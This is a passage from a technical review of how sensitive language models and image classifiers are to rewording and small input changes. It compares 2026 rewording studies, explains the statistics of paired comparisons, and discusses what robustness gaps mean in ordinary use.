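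Later work suggests that models are still sensitive to wording when answers are easy to grade or are graded by a model. Jiang and Zhai used puzzles with yes-or-no answers, which a grader is unlikely to misread, and rewording still reduced agreement by 6 to 11 points beyond the noise from repeated runs. Thakur and colleagues used a model grader and still found many answers that went from right to wrong. These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, because both later studies changed the questions themselves and Hua and colleagues did not.

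Bellibatlu and colleagues object that replacing grading rules with a model judge adds the judge's own sensitivity to wording. A benchmark normally keeps the judge's instructions fixed, so this sensitivity affects the score more than it affects the gap between two versions of a question. The judge's random mistakes are a bigger problem for worst-case accuracy. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, and a model answers 21 versions of a question correctly, the chance that the judge marks at least one of those answers wrong is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%.

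Testers can reduce the problem by reading a sample of the answers that went from right to wrong. They should also count refusals and malformed answers separately from wrong ones. On the passage-comparison task in *JudgeSense*, one Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of requests and gave malformed answers to 22.4%. If testers counted all of these as wrong choices, they would learn little about how well the model compares passages.

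### Comparing lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each in its original form and in one changed form. It loses 60 right answers and gains 30, so accuracy falls by 3 points. If the change makes no difference on average, a question whose result changed is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The 90 changed results are then like 90 coin tosses, and McNemar's test asks whether 60 heads is too many:

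$$z=\frac{\text{lost}-\text{gained}}{\sqrt{\text{lost}+\text{gained}}}=\frac{60-30}{\sqrt{90}}\approx 3.2$$

A result this far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

An analyst who ignored the pairing would compare the two accuracies, say 70% and 67%, as if they came from different sets of questions. The standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 0.9, and z would be only 1.4. Pairing reduces the standard error because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions. The 910 questions whose result did not change provide no evidence about whether changing the input helps or hurts.

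The same net drop can come from 300 losses and 270 gains. In that case z is about 1.3, which is weak evidence of a drop in accuracy even though far more results changed. Jiang and Zhai found a similar case with GPT-5-mini, which lost 278 right answers and gained 314 on 1,800 puzzles. About a third of its results changed, but its accuracy did not change significantly. The repeat control suggests most of those changes would have happened without any rewording.

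McNemar's test already allows for run-to-run noise in average accuracy, because noise alone produces losses and gains equally often. It no longer does so if the tester keeps only the questions that a model got right on the first run. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question would then score 100% on the originals and about 95% on any second run, reworded or not.

The test is also unsuitable for worst-case accuracy. When the original is among the allowed versions, a question can go from right to wrong but never from wrong to right, so just ten losses would give z = 3.2. The tester should instead compare worst-case results over the rewordings with worst-case results over the same number of repeats, question by question. If each question has several rewordings, the tester should average their scores before testing, because answers to versions of one question are not independent.

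### Detecting reuse of a test set

Developers who tune their models to the same test set for years can end up with a test error that is too low. Recht and colleagues checked for this by collecting new images. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) use altered versions of the existing test images to estimate the model's ordinary error a second time, then compare that estimate with its test error.

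For every test image that the model gets right, a search looks for a small shift that causes an error. This makes errors far more common than they are in the data, so each error needs a weight to correct for the search. The estimate is

$$\hat R_g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i)\neq y_i\big]\,h(x'_i),\qquad h(x')=\frac{1}{1+n(x')}$$

Here m is the number of test images, x′_i is the image after the search, and n(x′) is the number of neighbouring images that the search would move onto x′. Suppose ten images are equally likely and the model gets one wrong, so its error rate is 10%. If the search moves two neighbours onto the misclassified image, three of the ten count as errors. Weighting each by 1/3 brings the estimate back to 10%.

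This works only if the shift doesn't change the right answer, the search leaves alone any image the model already gets wrong, and a shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. The last condition rules out MNIST and CIFAR-10, because their images are centred. For ImageNet photographs, Werpachowski and colleagues allowed shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, which they could make by moving the crop window.

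If the model is independent of the test set, the weighted estimate and the ordinary test error have the same expected value. If developers have tuned the model to the test images, it may still err on slightly shifted versions that it has never met. The search finds these errors, so the two figures should differ. The test calculates the difference for each image and averages these differences to give T. It rejects independence at confidence level 1 − δ if

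$$|T|>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L}{m}}+\frac{4.5\,L}{m},\qquad L=\ln\frac{3}{\delta}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and 4.5 is three times 1.5, the width of the range they can take.

To check the method, Werpachowski and colleagues applied it to VGG16, an image classifier, and the 1.27 million images it was trained on. The test detected the classifier's dependence on those images with 99.9994% confidence. Comparing two separate confidence intervals, without pairing, failed to detect it even at 95%. On the ImageNet test set, the p-value for VGG16 was 0.96, which is no evidence of dependence. For ResNet50, which they trained 120 times, the p-value was 1.

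The negative result is weak evidence on its own, because the method also missed the model's known dependence on its training data when Werpachowski and colleagues used only as many training images as there are test images. But the result agrees with Recht and colleagues, who attributed the lower scores on new ImageNet images mainly to those images being harder.

Without a network's weights, a drop in its accuracy on shifted images is hard to interpret. Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022), in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, trained 16 networks that overfitted their training data to different degrees. They concluded that shifts and rotations were among the best ways to tell these networks apart. But the networks with anti-overfitting measures had also trained on shifted and rotated images. In the VGG family, one of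 these networks had a 42-point gap between training and validation accuracy, and its largest drop in accuracy between one strength of change and the next was 50 points. Two networks without those measures had smaller gaps, of 23 and 29 points, but larger drops, of 61 and 59 points. The drop therefore partly reflects whether a network was trained on shifted and rotated images.

### Memorised questions in language models

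Rewording can also test for memorisation in language models. A model that has memorised a benchmark question and its answer may do better on the original wording than on a new one. The weights used for images can't easily be applied here, because nobody knows how likely each wording of a question is. Testers therefore rely on the simple drop in accuracy, which may have causes other than memorisation.

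The model may be sensitive to wording on questions it has never seen, or the rewordings may be wrong. *FormInv* (2026) attributes part of a 22.2% failure rate on one group of reworded theorems to incorrect paraphrases. The model may also have learned a shortcut. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's puzzle generator listed people's names in the order they stood in. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on these puzzles scored 100.0% on original wordings and 99.9% on rewordings. When the researchers shuffled the names, its scores fell to 62.3% and 66.1%, because it had learned to read the answer off the list. It had not needed to memorise particular puzzles, since the generator could produce unlimited new ones.

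This case also shows that a problem can exist even when accuracy does not drop. The rewordings left the shortcut in place, so the gap was only 0.1 points. Similarly, a model that has memorised a question may still answer it correctly when it is reworded, especially if its training data contained paraphrases.

A better test compares the drop in accuracy on a public benchmark with the drop on new questions of the same type and difficulty, reworded by the same method. General sensitivity to wording should affect both. The comparison needs many questions, though. If accuracy falls by 3 points on 1,000 public questions and 1 point on 1,000 new ones, and each drop has a standard error of 0.9 points, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference is about −0.6 to 4.6.

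Changing a problem so that its right answer changes can give more specific evidence of memorisation. In the problem about four books, the total thickness is 188 mm. If the first book is 32 mm thick instead of 31, the fourth, which is twice as thick as the first, becomes 64 mm, and the total becomes 191 mm. A model could get the new problem wrong for many reasons, but if it answers 188, it has probably seen the original.

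## Gaps measured in language models

Published gaps for language models range from less than one point to more than fifty, sometimes for the same model on the same test. Four studies from 2026 supply most of the figures:

| Study | Models | Tests | Changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | 13, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1 | GSM8K, MATH-500, SimpleQA, TruthfulQA | Several paraphrases per question | Average accuracy mostly changes by 0 to 5 points |
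| Thakur and colleagues | 8 open-weight models, 7 to 34 billion parameters | GSM8K, MMLU, MATH-Hard | About 20 rewordings per problem, of 32 kinds | Best and worst case are 74.7 points apart on average |
| Romanou and colleagues | 8 in the main results, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Six multiple-choice tests | Typos, padding, added text and paraphrases, one at a time | Drops of 0 to 22 points, depending on the change |
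| Kostić and colleagues | 23, up to 235 billion parameters | MMLU, SQuAD, AMEGA | One version with synonyms, one with altered syntax | MMLU accuracy falls by 7.7 and 1.6 points |

MATH-500 and MATH-Hard, like GSM8K, contain mathematics problems. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In SQuAD the model finds an answer in a passage, and in AMEGA it answers questions about clinical cases.

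### Small average changes, many unstable questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrasing changed average accuracy on SimpleQA by at most 2.4 points. On TruthfulQA, some models gained up to 2.9 points and others lost up to 3.9. All 13 models lost accuracy on GSM8K, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The largest change on any test was 7.3 points, for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500.

Some of the GSM8K loss may come from invalid paraphrases. The six models that scored above 93% on the original questions lost similar amounts, between 4.3 and 6.3 points. If 5% of the paraphrases were invalid, a model with 94% accuracy would lose 4.7 points even if it were not sensitive to wording.

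Models answered many questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The highest share in the study was 47.55% of GSM8K questions, for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested. The share for GPT-4.1 was 15.05%.

The paper's figures for mixed questions, which a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, are inconsistent. On a test marked only right or wrong, the share of mixed questions equals best-case accuracy minus worst-case accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the best case is 96.5%, but the worst case is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, which implies 26.5% or 9.3% mixed questions. The 70.0% is more credible because the paper also reports that, for an average question, 94.7% of wordings give the more common result. The other 5.3% must come from mixed questions, and at most half of a question's wordings can give the less common result, so at least 10.6% of questions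 must be mixed, which is more than 9.3%. By the same reasoning, the figure for Qwen3-0.6B is probably about 65% instead of 47.55%.

The researchers also tried to improve answers by having seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more right answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. These results are weak evidence that paraphrasing helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has.

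### Worst cases over about twenty rewordings

Thakur and colleagues reworded 500 problems from each of three tests. Phi-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 38.2% in the worst case, but the model answered 99.2% of the problems correctly in at least one wording. Across all 24 combinations of model and test, an average of 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong under some rewording, and 28.8% went from wrong to right.

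The results varied widely with the kind of rewording. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of right answers wrong, and rewriting it in the style of a computer program made 41.2% wrong. The program style also corrected 21.6% of wrong answers, more than most other rewordings. Rewordings that kept a problem's length about the same made 19.6% of right answers wrong, compared with 28.9% for those that shortened it and 34.7% for those that more than doubled it.

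A model's confidence only partly predicted whether rewordings would break a right answer. Rewordings broke 18.5% of right answers when the model had assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 to the words of its original answer, and 38.1% when the average was below 0.85.

Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, has a suspicious baseline. It got only 48.0% of the original GSM8K problems right here, but 93.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. The two studies' figures for Llama-3.1-8B differ by only about 2 points, so something other than ability probably lowered Qwen3-8B's score, such as a length limit that cut off its answers.

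### Typos, padding and added text

Romanou and colleagues grouped their changes by type. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, from the most damaging change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Padding means adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added text includes personas and emotional appeals.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos and other word edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
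|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when the researchers added spaces around punctuation, 4.0 when they added a persona and 4.6 under free paraphrase, but less than 1 point under any padding. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.2 points when the spaces were added. Because three such different changes each lowered GPT-5's score by about 4 points, the cause may be a difference between test runs rather than the changes. Running the original questions again would help test this, but the study ran each version only once.

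Answers that the researchers' program could not extract may also have inflated the losses of Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers excluded these answers in a separate analysis, accuracy on the original questions was 92.0%, and three of the most damaging word edits lowered it by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The two figures are not directly comparable because the separate analysis pools all questions while the main one averages over tests. The loss was only slightly smaller, at 2.4 points, when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

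Scores dropped much more on two tests that require written answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, word edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. On GSM8K, padding lowered its score from 65.1% to 20.5%. But the same model got 94.2% of the original GSM8K questions right in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so the 65.1% is probably due to a problem with the set-up or the grading. Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score rose by 11.8 points with added text, which would also be surprising if the test measured only mathematical ability.

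Accuracy can also fall further when changes are combined. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, depending on which changes they used and in what order.

### Synonyms, syntax and irrelevant facts

Kostić and colleagues found that the effects of synonyms and syntax changes differed much less on SQuAD than on MMLU. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, by 3.4 points, and syntax changes lowered it by 2.7. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 points and syntax changes lowered it by 0.54.

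The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface wording than on grammar. But the rewriting removed technical terms, such as "Hierarchy of needs", from MMLU's answer options, which may explain part of the difference. On SQuAD, the researchers told the rewriting model not to change the answer text.

Results from Romanou and colleagues support this. Their paraphrases with changed vocabulary lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by only 0.8 points across six tests, including MMLU. The synonyms used by Kostić and colleagues lowered the same model's MMLU score by 9.3 points.

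Jiang and Zhai separately measured the effects of two changes to their puzzles about people standing in a line. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every statement from the opposite point of view lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

With irrelevant statements added, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy hardly changed. Most of these changes may be ordinary noise, since GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 25% of puzzles in the repeat control. If that rate also applies to the puzzles with irrelevant statements, the statements account for only about 4 of the 29 percentage points.

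### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, took part in three of the studies, with almost the same starting accuracy wherever two of them used the same test:

| Test | Study | Measure | Original | Changed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | *Same Question, Different Answers* | Average over paraphrases | 94.0% | 89.1% | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | *Same Question, Different Answers* | Worst case over paraphrases | 94.0% | 66.9% | 27.1 |
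| GSM8K | Thakur and colleagues | Worst case over rewordings | 94.8% | 38.0% | 56.8 |
| MMLU | Kostić and colleagues | One version, altered syntax | 81.4% | 79.1% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Kostić and colleagues | One version, synonyms | 81.4% | 71.8% | 9.6 |
| MMLU | Thakur and colleagues | Worst case over rewordings | 81.2% | 23.4% | 57.8 |

The choice of measure alone greatly affects the size of the gap. The first two rows use the same answers to the same questions, but the worst-case gap is more than five times the average gap.

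The number of rewordings explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. *Same Question, Different Answers* used about eight paraphrases of each GSM8K question, while Thakur and colleagues used about twenty rewordings of each problem. With only eight, Thakur and colleagues still found 88% of the problems whose results changed. If that share applied to GPT-OSS-20B's losses on GSM8K, eight rewordings would lower its accuracy by about 50 points, nearly twice the 27-point loss in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

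Most of the remaining difference must therefore come from the kinds of change, how they were checked and how the answers were graded. *Same Question, Different Answers* allowed only ordinary paraphrases and changes of tone. Thakur and colleagues also used program-style text, lists of smaller questions and ten personas, and no person checked their rewordings. They graded answers with a language model, while *Same Question, Different Answers* compared normalised numbers on mathematics problems. Neither study repeated the original questions to measure noise, and this noise widens both worst-case gaps.

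Figures of 5 and 57 points can both be right because the first is an average over ordinary paraphrases and the second is a worst case over many wordings, some of them unusual.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

Thakur and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording does not decrease as models improve. *Same Question, Different Answers* finds that larger models are more consistent. Kostić and colleagues find that larger models lose more than smaller ones on MMLU but less on the other two tests.

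Thakur and colleagues base their conclusion on the difference between lost and gained answers. This difference rises almost linearly with a model's original accuracy (correlation 0.98). Above 60% accuracy, losses exceeded gains in all twelve cases.

Much of this follows from arithmetic, since a strong model has few wrong answers left to correct. Let A be a model's original accuracy, a the share of its right answers that some rewording breaks, and b the share of its wrong answers that some rewording corrects. Then

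$$\text{lost}-\text{gained}=aA-b(1-A)=(a+b)A-b$$

If a and b were the same for every model, so that all were equally sensitive to wording, this would be a straight line with a correlation of 1.

The slope of the line is more informative. Across the 24 cases, a averages 0.81 and b averages 0.76. If every model had these averages, the slope would be 1.57. The measured slope is 1.08, so strong models lose less than they would if all models were equally sensitive. The GSM8K results show why:

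| Model | Original accuracy | Lost, in points | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers corrected | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8 | 60% | 81% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2 | 59% | 88% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 60.0 | 68% | 85% | 70.6% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 71.0 | 82% | 87% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 63.8 | 77% | 85% | 78.6% |
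| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6 | 94% | 83% | 88.4% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 46.6 | 97% | 78% | 87.2% |

The two strongest models lost more points than the two weakest, but a much smaller share of their right answers. They also had the fewest problems on which the result depended on wording. This second pattern reversed on MATH-Hard, where the result depended on wording for 46.6% of problems with Mistral-7B and 77.4% with GPT-OSS-20B, because Mistral-7B got more than half of the problems wrong in every wording.

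The share of right answers lost is also an imperfect measure of steadiness, because a weak model gets more of its right answers by luck, and those are the easiest to lose. Comparing models at equal accuracy reduces this problem. GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-Hard and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU both started at about 62% accuracy, and each lost 74% of its right answers. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that how hard a test is for a model matters more than the model's general strength.

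The MMLU result of Kostić and colleagues has a similar explanation. They found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size, on a logarithmic scale, and the number of points it lost to synonyms. But a model that is only guessing has nothing to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost 0.9 points. If we count only the accuracy above 25%, the larger models in the same family lose less:

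| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Lost to synonyms, in points | Share of accuracy above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

*Same Question, Different Answers* found a similar pattern. Of the GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly in the original wording, Qwen3-0.6B got at least one paraphrase wrong on 64%, and GPT-4.1 on 26%. When the six Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, the original and majority results agreed more often for all six on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. Reasoning can correct calculation errors but can't supply facts a model doesn't know, and on SimpleQA the two results agreed less often for four of the six models.

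Typos are a partial exception. Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging word edit lowered the score of every model, from Qwen3-4B to Claude Opus 4.5, by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Size helped only a little within the Qwen3 family, where the loss fell from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion.

A model that is steadier than others can still be unreliable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, testing them only on Qwen2.5-3B during training. The paraphrases also caused errors in larger models. Those models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but still failed on a notable share of questions when the researchers counted the worst result from five paraphrases.

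Overall, the evidence suggests that stronger models keep a larger share of their right answers when questions are reworded, even where their accuracy drops by more points.

### Effects on rankings

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts even a swap between two neighbours. The rank correlation between the original and changed orders measures how large the shifts were. Among six models, one swap of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and three separate swaps give 0.83. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. Added line breaks therefore reordered the models substantially, while most other changes were equivalent to a few swaps.

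The MMLU ranking barely changed in the study by Kostić and colleagues, although they call leaderboards unstable. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many of the 253 pairs among their 23 models change order. The τ of 0.98 for synonyms on MMLU means that two or three pairs changed order, and the lowest value, 0.87 for altered syntax on SQuAD and AMEGA, means that about 16 did. Some models still moved several places because many had similar scores. GPT-4.1-Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words.

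Deliberately chosen changes can lower accuracy much further. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, searched for small edits to MMLU questions that change one model's answer but leave the answers of several reference models alone. The target models, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, lost 38 to 44 points of accuracy, while the reference models lost at most 4. Models not used in the search lost at most 10 points, which suggests that most of the edited questions still had the same right answer.

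The edits that caused failures differed between models. Gemma-3-12B often failed after mild edits, such as a near-synonym or a change in capitalization. Qwen3.5-9B failed more often after cruder substitutions that damaged a technical term, some of which may have made the question itself worse. An earlier study, *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), used the same idea and found that putting unusual words in a technical question, or replacing "Answer:" with "note", could make one model fail without affecting others.

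Thakur and colleagues ranked their 32 kinds of rewording by how many right answers each one made wrong. The rankings for different models had an average correlation of 0.77, so largely the same kinds were harmful across models. This finding can be consistent with the results above, because a list of small questions may be hard for every model in general, while a particular synonym in a particular question affects only one. A tester who applies the same kinds of change to every model is thus unlikely to reverse the ranking of the models, but one who picks individual edits could put almost any of several similar models last.

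### Results on newer models

The main studies tested models that were well behind the best of late 2026. The strongest model Thakur and colleagues tested was GPT-OSS-20B, and the strongest in *Same Question, Different Answers* was GPT-4.1. Kostić and colleagues included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Romanou and colleagues published their results in October 2026 but used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and allowed it only minimal reasoning. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

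Some smaller tests cover more recent models. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety and reliability tests, includes rewrites in other styles and edits to individual words. Most models kept high accuracy on both, and most did better on word edits than on changes of style. Gemini 3 ranked first, with the Grok models close behind. Average accuracy across the ten test conditions rose from 82.4% for Qwen3.5-4B to 86.9% for Qwen3.5-122B. These figures are accuracies rather than gaps, so a high one may partly reflect an easy task.

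*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on turning an operator's request into service-level objectives, which are measurable targets for a computer service. The researchers used 716 requests and three rewordings of each. Rewording lowered the F1 score for valid requests in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. It had a larger effect on invalid requests. The share that models correctly rejected fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the losses, and with them the Qwen3.5 models and the larger Gemma model lost at most 2.5 points on valid requests. Those models still lost 4.4 to 11.4 points on rejections.

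*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about geographic data, including the newest commercial models. On paraphrased versions of simple questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, and a specialised system called Smart Search scored 66. The ranking was different in the main comparison, but that comparison used a different set of questions, so the paraphrasing may not be the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which could have given it an advantage, so the researchers advise caution about its score.

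## Judging what a gap means where nobody is attacking

An evaluator who has measured a gap still has to decide how much it matters. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages, and a search finds, for most messages, a two-letter change that makes the model err. If nobody wants to fool the model, this weakness might cause hundreds of errors a day or none, depending on how often customers happen to make those particular changes.

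### Why a weakness may matter without an attacker

Ordinary inputs may already contain the kind of detail that a search would add. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs, one with ordinary training and one trained against attacks. The ordinary version was more accurate overall, but it misclassified 2,140 photographs (4.3%) that the other classified correctly. The researchers attribute these errors to fine detail that points to the wrong class. Filtering out the finest detail corrected 31.8% of them.

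This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two models disagree on some images, and accuracy on a group of images that a model gets wrong can only improve when something changes. The same filter also caused errors on about 4,900 of the 33,071 photographs that both versions had classified correctly, seven times as many as it corrected. Cropping is more informative. When the researchers cut 2% off the edge, about a third of the 2,140 photographs left the group, and about as many others joined it. A slightly different framing, which any photographer might choose, changes some of the answers. But this doesn't show that a pixel pattern found by following the model's gradient would appear in a photograph.

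Scale can also make a rare failure important, but only if the chance of meeting it isn't vanishingly small. A failure that affects one request in a million occurs about once every ten days in a service with 100,000 requests a day, and 1,000 times a day in a service with a billion. But an error that a search finds easily can be far rarer than one in a million. If the boundary is flat and the nearest error is ten standard deviations of the noise away, random noise causes an error about once in 10²³ tries, or once in hundreds of billions of years at a billion requests a day.

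Someone who wants a refund may, without meaning any harm, reword the request until the model agrees. If the model wrongly approves 2% of such requests, independently for each wording, the user gets a wrong approval within five attempts 9.6% of the time and within twenty attempts 33% of the time. Even a crude search for errors can succeed quickly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits until a classifier trained against attacks made an error, which took a median of six tries. But a user tries only a handful of natural wordings, so the worst case over thousands of machine-made edits exaggerates the risk. A tester could instead measure how often a user gets a wrong approval within five natural rewordings.

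A single weakness can affect many cases at once. An app update that adds line breaks to every prompt affects every user, and in tests by Romanou and colleagues, such padding lowered one small model's score by more than 20 points. Adding a second copy of the model as a checker may not help. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they all fail. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors would together miss 0.25%, but two copies of one model might together miss nearly 5%.

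Changes tailored to one input carry over to other inputs much less often. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto another photograph, the second got the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. A tester worried about simultaneous failures should therefore look first at changes that software makes to every input, such as formatting, compression and translation.

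### Realistic threats and ordinary use

Even where attackers exist, they seldom need changes that are hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past an automatic filter, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

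Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagrees with the paper. He argues that the number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than how often those inputs occur in use and, for security, how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He recommends approximating the conditions of use when choosing between models.

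That choice can be a simple calculation. Let q be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, A a model's clean accuracy and W its accuracy under attack. Its overall accuracy is (1 − q)A + qW. A more robust model 2 beats an ordinary model 1 when

$$q>\frac{A_1-A_2}{(A_1-A_2)+(W_2-W_1)}$$

The attack-trained CIFAR-10 model of Robey and colleagues is 10 points less accurate than their ordinary one on clean images and 45.8 points more accurate under attack. It is therefore better overall only if attackers supply more than 17.9% of the inputs. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for another robust model was 7.1%. With no attackers, the ordinary model is better, unless training against attacks also helps with the changes that do occur.

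These arguments support Zhao's view that probabilistic measures suit settings without attackers, while worst-case measures are for security. Zhao adds that safety depends on the whole system, including its backups and human checks. A model that misreads 13% of messages with typos may do little harm if a clerk reads every message before acting on it, but considerable harm if its answer triggers a payment.

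Gilmer and colleagues see other reasons to study small changes. An error found by a search is still an error, and worth removing if possible. Small changes also let testers create new test items without labelling each one by hand, since an input very close to a labelled one should normally have the same label. To measure progress, they suggest testing on several kinds of random change and keeping some of those kinds out of training.

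### Whether artificial changes predict natural ones

Most tests use changes made by a computer. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that artificial damage often replaces natural changes because natural ones are expensive to collect. This works only if a model that copes with artificial fog also copes with real fog.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a more accurate model usually does better on any set of images. A model that falls from 90% to 76% still beats one that falls from 80% to 75% on the new images, although its gap is nearly three times as large. They therefore fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the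 new images from its accuracy on the old ones, and defined "effective robustness" as the amount by which a model exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness to artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. For robustness to attacks, the correlation was −0.05. No single artificial change predicted results consistently across the natural tests. Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several of them, and it helped little. The best such model dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected 8.6.

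These low correlations are a reason not to treat artificial damage as a general test of reliability. But they are less relevant to small changes, because ImageNetV2 contains different and slightly harder photographs, not altered copies of the old ones.

Neighbouring frames of a video are a closer match, since they look almost the same to a person. Taori and colleagues took the worst frame from a short stretch around each chosen one. Models trained against attacks did better on these frames than their general accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But the training had lowered their general accuracy so much that they were rarely the better choice. On the worst frames, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same architecture (ResNet-50) without such training in the first collection, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

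Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, once on clear pictures with artificial damage and once on pictures taken in real bad weather or at night. The average scores had a correlation of 0.759 across models, but individual conditions varied widely:

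| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a change that looks right to the tester may be the wrong one to use.

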